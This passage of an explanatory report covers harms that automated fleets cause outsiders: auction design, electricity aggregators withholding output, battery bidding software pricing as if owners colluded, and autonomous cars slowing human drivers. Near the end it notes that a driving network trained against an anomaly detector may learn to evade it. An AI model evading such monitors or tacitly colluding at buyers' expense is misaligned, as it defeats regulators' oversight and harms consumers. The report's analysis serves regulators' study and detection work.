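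Critics object that no trade can set a new price between auctions. In Aldridge's own model, batch auctions left traders worse off than a continuous public exchange, partly because people in a hurry had to wait. With auctions every tenth of a second, a pension fund would wait a twentieth of a second on average, so I doubt it would care. A firm that needs to offset its risk at once in another market has a stronger complaint. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) points out that if auctions are too frequent, only one fast trader may arrive in time for a given auction, and then nobody bids against it. Even so, fast traders in the paper's model gained less from auctions than from continuous trading.

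The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with Korean stocks, partly to allow for the pandemic. After the switch, market makers lost more to traders who acted on their out-of-date prices. Trading costs rose in the busiest stocks and stayed about the same in the quieter ones. Some measures of how accurately prices reflected information improved and others got worse.

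Others judged the switch a success. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reported that spreads fell and that the number of shares on offer in the order book more than doubled. The company is a market maker, so it has an interest in the answer. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang that found better liquidity and more accurate prices for small and medium-sized companies. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more. As with travel times on the two roads, overall measures of the market can improve even when outsiders lose.

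Taiwan didn't test the proposal itself, because its auctions were five seconds apart rather than a tenth of a second. Twu and Wang (2018) found in *Call auction frequency and market quality* that overall market quality improved when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Even shorter intervals might have reduced the delay further without bringing back the races, but the exchange moved straight to continuous trading.

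Exchanges have a commercial reason to prefer continuous trading: they earn more when more shares change hands, and races between trading programs add to the volume. The Taiwan Stock Exchange reported that trading value rose by more than 80 per cent after it switched to continuous trading, although the pandemic may account for part of the rise. In 2021, the American exchange operator Cboe won approval for batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to run them alongside continuous trading.

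European exchanges already run periodic auctions, which handled 13 per cent of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in April 2026, against 52 per cent for continuous trading on public order books, according to Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). But these auctions don't yet set prices independently. A 2019 review by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, found that 99.9 per cent of orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere. Investors who use the auctions may avoid the races, but the races can continue in the market that supplies the prices.

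Regulators have not settled on a remedy. In June 2025, America's Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew 14 proposed rules, including one that would have sent many small investors' orders to brief auctions. In April 2026, ESMA asked for views on how Europe's stock markets work and promised to respond in the second half of the year. A&O Shearman's *ESMA call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) reports that ESMA found markets were working well overall and that some trading had moved from continuous order books to other methods, including frequent batch auctions. Traders made that shift by choice, and continuous trading remains the main source of prices.

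## How can a fleet of batteries, solar panels or flexible loads harm other electricity users?

Many wholesale electricity markets already run frequent auctions like those Budish and colleagues proposed for shares. In eastern Australia, for example, an auction sets the price every five minutes. These auctions make speed far less valuable, but a large seller can still gain by holding back, as the simulated trading programs did. Owners of flexible equipment can also overload a local line or leave others to pay for the network.

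### How the market sets a price

Power stations, solar farms and batteries each offer electricity at a price. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it can meet demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everybody, as Eschenbaum explains in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026). Suppose buyers need 1,000 MWh in one hour. Solar panels offer 100 MWh at $0 per MWh, other plants offer 900 MWh at prices up to $50, and a gas plant offers more at $60. The operator doesn't need the gas plant, so every seller gets $50 per MWh, including the solar owners.

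Electricity prices differ by location because power lines have limited capacity. If the line from a windy region to a city is full, any extra electricity for the city has to come from a plant on the city's side, even if wind turbines in the windy region are idle. The price might then be $20 in the windy region and $60 in the city. A fleet with a tiny share of the whole market can therefore be a major seller in the city when the line is full.

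An aggregator is a company that manages many small devices, such as rooftop panels, home batteries and car chargers, and deals with the grid operator on their behalf. This is useful because an operator cannot negotiate with thousands of households, but it also combines many small sellers into one large seller.

### Selling less at a higher price

Suppose one aggregator controls all 100 MWh of solar power in the example. If it switches off a tenth of the panels, the gas plant has to supply the missing 10 MWh, and the price rises to $60.

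| | Full output | 10 MWh held back | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator's revenue | 100 × $50 = $5,000 | 90 × $60 = $5,400 | +$400 |
| Other plants' revenue | 900 × $50 = $45,000 | 900 × $60 = $54,000 | +$9,000 |
| Gas plant's revenue | $0 | 10 × $60 = $600 | +$600 |
| Buyers' total bill | $50,000 | $60,000 | +$10,000 |

Most of the buyers' extra $10,000 goes to other plants for electricity they would have supplied anyway. If the gas plant costs $60 per MWh to run, the $600 spent running it is wasted, because it burns fuel to replace free sunlight. The other $9,400 is a transfer from buyers to sellers. A battery that withholds energy wastes less, since it can still sell that energy later. If the later sale displaces a plant that costs $45 per MWh to run, the waste is $15 per MWh instead of $60.

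Ten separate owners with 10 MWh each would not hold back output, because an owner who switched off would lose $500 while the other nine would gain $100 each. A company that runs all ten sets of panels would lose the $500 but collect the $900. At these prices, holding back 10 MWh is profitable only for a fleet with more than 60 MWh to sell. It would not be profitable if the aggregator had already sold its full output at a fixed price, because it would then have to buy the missing 10 MWh at $60 per MWh.

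### Calculating the most profitable cut

Azizan Ruhi, Dvijotham and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets*, studied this tactic, which they call strategic curtailment. A conventional power station can publish its repair schedule, but a grid operator cannot check afterwards whether a particular set of panels really had no sun. The aggregator in their model chooses how much output to cut at each node, meaning each point where generators or customers connect to the grid. It maximises the sum over its nodes of

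new price × (available output − cut) − old price × available output

The problem is hard because the new prices come from a second optimisation, in which the grid operator minimises the cost of supply within the limits of the lines. A cut at one node can change the price at another. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Finding the best cut is much easier if the aggregator has only one node. As the aggregator cuts more, the price there never falls, and it rises in steps when a line or generator reaches or leaves a limit. The best cut is always at the edge of a step, so a program can check the edges one by one.

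Local distribution grids usually branch like a tree, without loops, which also makes the most profitable cuts easier to compute. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues' algorithm starts at the tips of the branches and works back to the root. At each junction, it records the best profit available further out for every combination of price, flow and cut, rounded to a chosen precision. Once those three values are fixed, the algorithm can solve the branches beyond the junction separately. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, but halving the permitted error can multiply the running time by 512.

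In a small example with six nodes and three full lines, the aggregator cut its output by 0.04 per cent, from 375.20 to 375.05 MW. The cut changed which limits were binding and raised the price at the aggregator's node by 29 per cent, from $20 to $25.80. The aggregator gained $2,172 an hour. In tests on standard networks of 14, 30 and 57 nodes, where the aggregator had 10 MW of generation at each node it owned, cuts of 1 per cent often raised its profit by more than 25 per cent. The gain usually grew as it added nodes.

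These results assume conditions that favour the aggregator. The researchers raised demand until some lines were full, gave the aggregator complete knowledge of the network, paid it the real-time price for everything it sold, and left out rival aggregators. Real companies know less and often sell in advance, so the figures are a poor guide to how much manipulation takes place. But the regulator can run the same algorithm to find where manipulation would be profitable.

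### Batteries that hold back

Australia publishes every battery's bids, so the evidence there is better. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*, sellers revised their offers 73 million times in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020. Batteries with automated bidding made most of these changes. Frequent revision can make the market more efficient, but it also makes misconduct harder to spot.

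The AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales. When supply was tightest, the two whose owners had no other power plants offered 60 per cent of their capacity at prices low enough to sell, while the five in larger portfolios offered 35 per cent. Like the aggregator with 90 MWh left to sell, a company with other plants gains more from a high price. The pattern was similar in Victoria but less clear in Queensland and South Australia. Seven batteries are a small sample. The AER found no sustained market power across the market as a whole, but said some portfolios' behaviour might reflect market power.

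Batteries with different owners can also act as one fleet if they use the same software. Eschenbaum studied bids from April 2025 to February 2026, when two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity with known software. The test took electricity that a battery had priced too high to sell in the evening peak, lowered its price until it would sell, and recalculated the market's result. If the owner would have earned more, even after allowing for the value of keeping the energy for later, the original bid had not maximised the owner's profit. Eschenbaum then looked for a weight λ that would explain the bid:

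owner's gain from selling more + λ × effect on other owners' batteries with the same software ≤ 0

For example, if selling more would have earned the owner $50 but cost the others $80, any λ above 0.625 would explain why the battery held back. The estimates of λ were mostly at or near 1 when one product controlled about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. The software behaved as if its customers shared their profits, giving weight to other sellers' earnings at the expense of electricity buyers. The effect disappeared below 30 per cent.

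Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 made-up groups of batteries that used different software but had the same capacity, and none explained the bids as well. That is strong evidence that the software matters. The weakest part is Eschenbaum's estimate of the value of stored energy. In two of the eight cases tested, a hidden cost of $8 or $11 per MWh would explain the bids equally well, and the estimate could be off by about $11. The bids also aren't enough to tell whether anybody designed the software to behave this way.

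The estimated cost to consumers was 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, or about three cents per MWh of electricity used in the market. Average prices in 2025 were between $95 and $119 per MWh, according to ESD News' *Renewables easing wholesale electricity market pressure*. The harm is small so far, but the number of batteries is growing quickly, and a competition authority that looked only at who owned them would miss the harm.

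### When holding back is reasonable

A high asking price alone does not prove manipulation. In 2024, batteries in California asked on average $230 per MWh more than the day-ahead price, according to figures cited by Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026) in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*. They modelled a battery too small to affect any price and found that it could bid similarly.

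Suppose a battery has 1 MWh left and could sell it now for $80. Later that evening, there is a 90 per cent chance that the price will be $50 and a 10 per cent chance that it will be $1,000. Waiting would earn $145 on average, so the battery should hold the energy. If the high price would reflect a real shortage, other users also benefit from the wait, because the energy will be available when they need it most. Yinjun-Wang and Udell also found that uncertainty can instead lower the minimum selling price of a battery with plenty of stored energy.

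Uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the gap in New South Wales, because both groups of batteries operated on the same evenings. But their operators may have had different contracts or attitudes to risk.

Some battery owners have profited without moving the market price. California compensates owners when instructions from the grid operator, CAISO, cause them to lose money, and batteries received about $18 million of these payments in the real-time market in 2024. Ali Karimian of the energy company GridBeyond told Energy-Storage.news, in *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process*, that the state's market monitor had found owners shaping their bids to trigger the payments. Batteries' share of all such payments fell from 13 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent in 2025, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026),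 which the monitor wrote.

### Cheaper electricity all the same

Defenders of batteries can point to falling prices. Australia's battery capacity rose from 2.2 to 6.1 GW in 2025, according to AER. *How Australia's energy markets are evolving* (2026), by the market operator AEMO, reports that average wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were 47 per cent lower than a year earlier. In California, CAISO found that prices in 2025 were close to competitive levels and that the total cost of wholesale electricity fell by 6 per cent. New batteries also helped reduce the number of hours in which a few large sellers could have dominated the day-ahead market.

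Batteries were not the only cause. Both places also had more renewable power, and California had lower demand and no repeat of the extreme conditions of January 2024. But a battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is scarce, which adds supply when other users need it. According to AER, the new capacity made Australia's market less vulnerable to power-station failures and spells of low wind.

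An aggregator can lower prices by adding solar power and still exercise market power by withholding some of it. Suppose that without the aggregator's 100 MWh of solar power, the operator would have needed a plant costing $80 per MWh, and buyers would have paid $80,000. If the aggregator builds the panels and withholds 10 MWh, buyers pay $20,000 less than they would with no panels, but $10,000 more than they would with full output. If it instead takes over panels that independent owners were already running and withholds the same amount, buyers pay $10,000 more than before.

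Competition determines how much of the benefit reaches buyers. *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) simulated a simplified market and found that storage helped even when its operators bid strategically. With three rival operators, the results came close to the best possible. When the transmission line into an area is full, though, only one of a region's three rivals may be able to supply that area. Rivals that use the same bidding software also might not compete much.

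### Charging at the same moment

A fleet can also overload the local network when it draws power, even if it is too small to affect the market price. Suppose a transformer can carry 200 kW and serves 50 homes, 30 of which have an electric car. Overnight, the homes use 25 kW in total, not counting the cars. Each car needs 14 kWh, which takes two hours at 7 kW, and a cheap rate runs from midnight to six. If every car starts charging at midnight, the cars draw 210 kW and the total of 235 kW overloads the transformer. If the cars charge in three groups of ten, one after another, the total is only 95 kW, and every car is still fully charged by six at the same cheap rate.

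If charging is scheduled only to minimise drivers' bills, staggered and simultaneous charging rank equally when they cost the same. If one hour is slightly cheaper than the rest, bills are lowest when the cars crowd into that hour. The neighbours share the risk of a power cut and the cost of any upgrade. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (Zocca, Liang and colleagues, 2021) warns that existing grids could not support large numbers of electric cars, especially if they charge at similar times, but it doesn't measure the problem.

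A price that responds to demand corrects part of this. When many batteries charge in a cheap hour, the wholesale price rises and some of them wait. Australian batteries already compete in this way. In early 2024, 90 per cent of their offers to charge required a price below zero, and two years later 68 per cent did, the AER reports. But a fixed night rate stays the same however many batteries are charging, and a regional wholesale price barely moves when one street's transformer is overloaded.

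Network companies can instead limit how much power each home draws from the grid or feeds into it, whatever the fleet's objective. A fixed limit has to be safe at the worst hour. If the 50 homes use 150 kW in the evening, only 50 kW is left for the 30 cars, or 1.7 kW each, and charging a car would take more than eight hours. A limit that changes with the spare capacity, called a dynamic operating envelope, could allow each car 5.8 kW overnight, which would charge it in under two and a half hours.

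The same approach works for solar panels, which can push the local voltage too high on a sunny afternoon. The company then has to decide whose output to cut. Homes at the far end of a line usually raise the voltage most, so cutting their output first wastes the least solar power, but it penalises people for where they live. Limiting every home equally is fairer but wastes more power.

### Leaving others to pay for the network

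Large flexible users can shift costs onto others by switching off at the right moments. Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage network according to how much each user draws in four 15-minute intervals, the ones with the highest demand in each of four summer months. Suppose the network costs $10 million a year and total demand in those intervals is 100 MW, of which a bitcoin mine uses 20 MW. The mine owes $2 million. If it correctly predicts the four peaks and switches its computers off, it owes nothing and everyone else pays the full $10 million.

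Households can't do the same because their bills usually depend on total consumption, so a family that turns everything off at the peak saves almost nothing (Bennett and Piracci, 2026). Meanwhile, large flexible users have become better at predicting the peaks, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026).

The mine's defence is that engineers build the network for the peaks, so a user who stays off at those times should pay less. This holds if the mine's absence lets the state build fewer lines, but not if the state needs new lines to supply the mine during the rest of the year, or if the grid is under more strain later in the evening, when solar output fades. In a draft report described in K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), the state regulator's staff said that users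 were cutting their charges without reducing the costs they cause by as much. The staff expected the problem to grow as more crypto mines and certain data centres connect.

In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed using twelve monthly peaks instead of four, each measured over 30 minutes, in its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments to §25.192 and §25.193 and New §25.252*. The commission is also preparing rules that would make large users start paying for network capacity as soon as it is available to them, even before they begin operating. BTW Media reports that the commission expects to finish those rules by December.

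Using twelve peaks would make the charge more expensive to avoid, but some users would still avoid it. Suppose the mine stops for two hours on the five likeliest days of each month. It would stop for 120 hours a year, up from 40 under the present system, and give up 2,400 MWh of computing instead of 800 to save the same $2 million. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if the mine lost less than $833 per MWh, down from $2,500. At that threshold, a data centre that loses $1,000 per MWh would keep running and pay its share, while a bitcoin mine that loses $50 would still switch off.

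## How can one tell that outsiders are being harmed?

When the bitcoin mine in the Texas example avoids its $2 million share of the network's cost, that amount is added to other customers' bills. But no bill records the time a motorist loses to a fleet, so someone has to estimate how long the trip would have taken otherwise. That estimate depends heavily on which alternative is used for comparison.

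### Worse off than what?

In an earlier version of the two-road example, 900 drivers split evenly between A and B out of habit, while a self-interested fleet sent all 100 of its cars to A. The table compares the outsiders' trips with the trips they would have had if the 100 cars had done something else.

| What the 100 cars do | Trip on A (minutes) | Trip on B (minutes) | Outsiders' mean trip | Outsiders' loss from the fleet, by comparison |
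|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take A (the self-interested fleet) | 16 | 19.5 | 17.75 | – |
| Split evenly, with people driving | 15 | 20 | 17.5 | 0.25 |
| Stay off the roads | 14 | 19.5 | 16.75 | 1 |
| All take B | 14 | 20.5 | 17.25 | 0.5 |

Letting software choose the routes delays outsiders by a quarter of a minute. That is the right figure for a city deciding whether drivers may let software do this, since the same 100 trips will take place anyway. Having the cars on the road at all delays outsiders by a full minute, and three-quarters of that delay would remain if people drove the cars. The full minute is the figure to use for a taxi service whose passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. The operator could have spared outsiders half a minute by sending its own passengers the slow way.

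An operator will quote the quarter of a minute and its critics the full minute, and both will be right. The best-known philosophical definition of harm doesn't settle which figure to use. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms people if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) turns this comparison into a formula, which defines the harm of a decision as how much better off someone would have been, on average, if the AI system had made a stated default decision instead.

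Even a comparison with a stated alternative can miss harm if someone else is ready to do the same damage. If a second company would send 100 cars to A when the first withdrew, outsiders would take 17.75 minutes either way, so the first fleet seems not to harm them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a similar case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. Intuitively, the drone still harmed the refugees. The paper's definition of a cause lets the analyst hold some actual facts fixed while changing the event in question. If the analyst holds fixed that the second company's cars stayed away, removing the first fleet cuts the outsiders' trip to 16.75 minutes, so the first fleet did cause the delay.

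On this account, an event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default. People may disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shows what a dispute is about. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, who claims he could have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. Swerving left him better off than if the car had done nothing, but it harmed him if the default is the escape he describes.

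Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, see no need for a default level of welfare and compare only the actual outcome with the alternative. That is simpler when the harm is measured in travel time. For Chuck Hudson's sleep, a default seems better, because the street should be quiet at one in the morning even if another company's taxi would otherwise have parked there.

### Simulation before release

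In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same morning with the fleet, without it, or with people driving its cars, so they can use any of these baselines. *RouteRL* (2025) describes a simulator for such experiments and argues that they should be run before driverless cars join a city's traffic. One of its examples examines whether a driver in Manhattan would do better to keep driving or to join the 12.5 per cent who switch to cars that minimise everyone's travel time.

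*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a standard test, the Urban Routing Benchmark. It covers 29 real traffic networks with realistic demand patterns, and includes several learning programs, three baseline methods for comparison, and performance measures designed for traffic.

Akman and colleagues found that the learning programs "rarely outperformed humans", despite long and expensive training. A fleet could therefore slow other people down without gaining anything, simply because its software chooses routes badly.

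Any such simulated result is only as reliable as its model of how people respond. Simulation is more trustworthy for an electricity auction than for commuters, whose behaviour follows no comparable set of written rules. The auction's rules are written down and its bids are recorded, so Eschenbaum could change a battery's bid and recalculate the price.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, that fleets can't do all their learning in simulation without an accurate model of human route choice. But if fleets learn on live streets, their experiments harm other people, who will change their own routes in ways the software can't predict. The researchers therefore ask city authorities to monitor and evaluate the routing programs that companies propose.

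The learning could take a long time. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) summarises the experiments behind the position paper. On a network of just two routes, some programs never found the best solution, and others needed the equivalent of several years of commuting. Once departure times varied and human drivers adapted, the cars failed to find it even after extensive training. If learning added 30 seconds to each outsider's trip for two years, and then left the trip 10 seconds shorter than it was originally, outsiders would need another six years to make up the lost time.

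The position paper assumes that companies will let many cars learn routes at the same time. An operator could instead start from ordinary navigation and change a few routes at a time, which would be much less disruptive. The case for monitoring is still strong, because outsiders cannot tell which method a company has chosen.

### Before and after

Once a fleet is on the road, the simplest check is to compare outsiders' trips with those they made before it arrived. Residents usually complain in these terms, and the comparison has some philosophical support. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the view that people are harmed when they become worse off than they were, and finds it more plausible than the counterfactual view that they are harmed when they are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

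Comparing people's situation before and after a fleet arrives can mislead in either direction. Suppose a road-widening scheme would have cut the average trip from 17.5 minutes to 16.5, but a fleet arrived at the same time and the trip fell only to 17. Drivers would appear to have gained half a minute, even though their trips are half a minute longer than they would have been without the fleet. In a snowy winter, the fleet might be blamed for delays caused by the weather. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version that keeps the historical baseline but requires the event to have caused the loss, which would at least clear the fleet of blame for the snow.

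A comparison group removes part of the error. Indriawan and colleagues used Korean stocks as a comparison group for Taiwan's, whose exchange changed its rules at the start of the pandemic. If trips lengthened by 0.25 minutes in the fleet's city and by 0.15 minutes in a similar city without a fleet, the fleet's estimated effect would be 0.10 minutes. This assumes that travel times would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the fleet. Researchers can check whether travel times in the two cities moved together in earlier years, but only if someone recorded them before the fleet arrived.

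### Field experiments on a shared road

Software companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing them with the other half. This method gives wrong results on a shared road, because cars in each half delay cars in the other. For example, the operator might give its self-interested routing program to 50 of its 100 cars and let the other 50 keep splitting evenly between roads A and B. Road A would then carry 525 cars and take 15.5 minutes, while road B would carry 475 and take 19.75 minutes.

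| Group | Mean trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 50 fleet cars with the program | 15.5 |
| 50 fleet cars without it | 17.625 |
| 900 outsiders | 17.625 |
| Everybody, if no car had the program | 17.5 |

The program appears to save 2.125 minutes when cars with it are compared with cars without it, but it saves its users only 2 minutes. The other 0.125 is the delay they cause to the cars without it, so the program looks better the more it delays those cars. If the company then installs it in all 100 cars, the saving falls to 1.5 minutes and the outsiders' loss doubles from 0.125 to 0.25 minutes.

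The same design can miss a harm completely. If cars with a new program block a lane and delay everybody by a minute, both halves of the fleet lose a minute, so the difference between them is zero. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another's result.

Researchers can solve this problem by switching the whole fleet at once. On randomly chosen days all 100 cars use the program, and on the others they split as people would. Outsiders' trips take 17.75 minutes on program days and 17.5 on the others. The measured harm depends on the baseline, so if the cars instead stay in the depot on the other days, the difference is the full minute.

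Drivers also rely on their memory of earlier trips. In Jamróz and colleagues' simulation, they gave 20 per cent weight to their latest trip, so if a road's travel time changed for good, a driver would need ten trips on it before their estimate reflected about 89 per cent of the change. If the fleet switches every day, outsiders hardly have time to respond, and the experiment measures their loss before they adapt. To measure the loss that persists, the operator could switch every four weeks and discard the data from the first two weeks of each period.

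Alternatively, the fleet can use the program in some districts and not in others, so both groups have the same weather. But cars that avoid one district may crowd the next, which spoils the comparison. Leaving a wide gap between the districts and swapping them after a few weeks both help. Comparing whole cities would nearly eliminate the spillover, but few operators serve enough cities for that.

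### How many days a test would need

A loss of 0.25 minutes on a trip of 17.5 is 1.4 per cent. As a rough rule, the number of observations needed with the program on, and again with it off, is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

with both quantities in per cent. The standard deviation measures how much observations vary around their average. The factor of 16 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none.

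If individual trips vary by 20 per cent, n is about 3,300, and the 900 outsiders would complete that many in four mornings. But everyone who drives on the same morning meets the same rain and the same accidents, so their trips aren't independent. Treating each day's average as one observation is safer. The variations in the next table are assumptions, since the real values differ from city to city.

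| Variation in the daily average | Days needed, on and off together | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 410 | 20 months |
| 3% | About 150 | 7 months |
| 2% | About 65 | 3 months |

Researchers can reduce the variation by adjusting for the weather, the day of the week and traffic on a similar road that the fleet doesn't use. If they discard half the days to let drivers adapt, the experiment takes twice as long.

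A smaller fleet is much harder to test. With 10 cars instead of 100, the outsiders' loss falls to 0.14 per cent, so the experiment needs a hundred times as many days. Even at the lowest variation in the table, it would take 26 years. The 990 outsiders would still lose a combined 25 minutes or so every morning. A test that finds no loss is therefore very weak evidence that a fleet with 1 per cent of the traffic does no harm. Researchers would do better to test where the cars are concentrated, such as outside an airport.

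### Averages and the people behind them

A city that measured only total travel time could miss the harm, however much data it had. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 cars in the German city of Ingolstadt. People drove all of them for 300 days, then self-interested autonomous cars replaced 40 per cent of the drivers and trained for 10,000 simulated days. In the 100 days after training, the fleet's travel times were 3.7 per cent shorter than before it arrived, while human drivers' were 1.7 per cent longer. The average travel time across both groups fell by 0.5 per cent.

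Human drivers lost at every fleet share the researchers tried, both there and in the French town of Provins. But the drivers had stopped learning when the fleet arrived and kept choosing among their usual four routes with the same probabilities. They might have lost less if they had been able to adapt.

The average for outsiders can also hide losses to some of them. In the two-road example, only the outsiders on road A lose time. The baseline in the next table is the case where people drive the fleet's cars.

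| Measure | Two-road example |
|---|---|
| Change in mean trip, all 1,000 drivers | +0.075 minutes |
| Change in mean trip, fleet | −1.5 minutes |
| Change in mean trip, outsiders | +0.25 minutes |
| Share of outsiders who lose | 50% |
| Mean loss of those who lose | 1 minute |

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines the last two measures as a "harm rate", the share of people worse off under one action than under another, and a "harm value", the size of the loss. Both apply to an action that does better on average, when the people it harms are easy to overlook.

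A city should also report results by place and time of day, and separately for people who have no other route, like the locals in the earlier example who lost two and a half minutes each. It should choose these groups before the experiment starts. If it examines 20 groups afterwards, about one will show a statistically significant effect by chance, even if the fleet affects none of them.

The share of people who lose is hard to measure. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), Sawant and Stensrud explain that a randomised trial shows the spread of outcomes under each treatment, but not both outcomes for the same person. Suppose that without the fleet, half of all trips take 15 minutes and half take 20, and that with it, half take 16 and half take 21. Everybody may have lost a minute, or the 15-minute drivers may now take 21 minutes and the 20-minute drivers 16, so that only half have lost time. The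 average loss is one minute either way. Commuters repeat the same trip, so researchers could narrow this down by following the same drivers on many days with the program on and off, though this would reduce the drivers' privacy.

Counting the people made worse off can also be very misleading when software changes in steps. Sawant and Stensrud describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Software updates could produce the same pattern, as in this invented example with three equal groups of commuters.

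| Software version | Group 1 (minutes) | Group 2 (minutes) | Group 3 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First update | 19 | 19 | 25 |
| Second update | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Third update | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Every update shortens the trip for two groups out of three, but after the third update everyone takes three minutes longer than at the start. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, because a series of improvements in the average can't leave it worse than at the start. Here the average trip gets a minute longer with each update, so this comparison would have caught the problem. But the average alone would have missed the people made worse off in Ingolstadt. A regulator therefore needs both the average and a count of who gains and who loses, and should compare each new version with the original traffic as well as the previous version.

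### Checking the software itself

For a fleet too small to show up in traffic data, a regulator could examine its driving program directly. Pan and colleagues set up a test of this idea, Polynomaly, using the networks from their merging experiment and some others. A detector gets a trusted network that people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether an unknown network is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true score.

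The detectors run the unknown network in simulation and, at regular intervals, compare the actions it is likely to take with those the trusted network would take in the same situation. One kind of detector averages the differences over the run, and another uses the gap between the largest and smallest. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

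All three detectors performed poorly, each scoring below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. On the merging task in which average speed replaced commute time, the two averaging detectors scored 53 and 55 per cent, while the range detector scored 71. When the reward covered only speeds near the merge, both averaging detectors scored 75 per cent and the range detector scored 57. The scores are also imprecise, because each task had only 10 to 23 networks.

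These detectors compare only what a network does in a given situation. The penalty for unusual driving that Laidlaw and colleagues later used in training also takes into account which situations the network gets into. The difference matters on the ramp, because the trusted network might also keep a boxed-in car still, but it would seldom let the car get boxed in.

All these methods detect unusual driving rather than harmful driving. A detector that treats ordinary motorists' driving as normal would have flagged the cars near Nashville, because they held back to smooth the traffic behind them. It would pass a fleet that pushed in exactly as often as people do. Pan and colleagues add that if developers train a network against a detector, the network may learn to evade it, so a regulator would be wise to keep its detector secret.

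## How can outsiders be counted in the objective?

The most direct way to make a fleet take account of outsiders is to add their costs to the quantity it minimises:

fleet's own cost + w × outsiders' cost

The weight w sets how much outsiders' time counts relative to passengers' time. At w = 0 the fleet considers only its passengers' time. At w = 0.5 it will give up at most half a minute of its passengers' time to save outsiders one minute, and at w = 1 it counts everyone's time equally.

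Take again the 900 drivers who split evenly between roads A and B out of habit, and the fleet of 100 cars. If the fleet sends f cars to A, the total travel times in minutes are

fleet: 2,050 − 7.5f + 0.03f²

outsiders: 15,525 + 4.5f

Each fleet car that takes A instead of B delays the 450 outsiders on A by a total of nine minutes and saves the 450 outsiders on B a total of four and a half minutes. If the fleet minimises its own total travel time plus w times the outsiders' total, the number of cars it sends on A is f = 125 − 75w, limited to between 0 and 100.

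| Weight w | Fleet cars on A | Fleet's mean trip (minutes) | Outsiders' mean trip | Mean of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 16.00 | 17.75 | 17.58 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 16.42 | 17.65 | 17.53 |
| 1 | 50 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 17.50 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 19.12 | 17.35 | 17.53 |
| 5/3 or more | 0 | 20.50 | 17.25 | 17.58 |

Giving outsiders' time a weight below one third doesn't change any car's route. With all 100 cars on A, moving one to B adds 3.5 minutes to its passenger's trip and saves the rest of the fleet about two minutes in total. The fleet therefore loses 1.5 minutes, while outsiders save 4.5. An optimiser will make that move only if an outsider's minute counts for at least a third of a fleet passenger's minute. An operator could set the weight to 0.3 and truthfully advertise that its fleet takes outsiders into account, even though no cars would be rerouted.

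Giving outsiders a weight of 1 restores the optimum, and any higher weight makes the fleet favour them too much. A fleet that sends every car to B wastes as much time overall as a selfish one, because it adds 300 minutes to its own passengers' travel time to save outsiders 225.

Using averages instead of totals can matter as much as the choice of weight. If the operator adds the *average* passenger's trip to the *average* outsider's trip, each outsider gets only a ninth of a passenger's weight, because there are nine times as many outsiders. The method sounds fair, but a ninth is below one third, so all 100 cars still go to A.

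### Averages, worst cases and losses

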